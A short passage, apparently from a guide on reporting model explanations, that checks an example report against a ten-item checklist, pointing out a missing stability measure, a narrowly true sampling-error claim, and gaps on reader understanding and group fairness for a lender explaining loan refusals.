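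The checklist can also expose gaps in a report, including this example. Item 9 requires at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, but the example gives only infidelity, which measures faithfulness. The claim of "no sampling error" in item 7 is true only for the 1,000 reference samples used, and a different sample would give somewhat different scores.

None of the ten items covers whether the intended readers understood the explanation, or whether it is equally faithful for different groups. A lender that explains loan refusals to applicants would need to add both.
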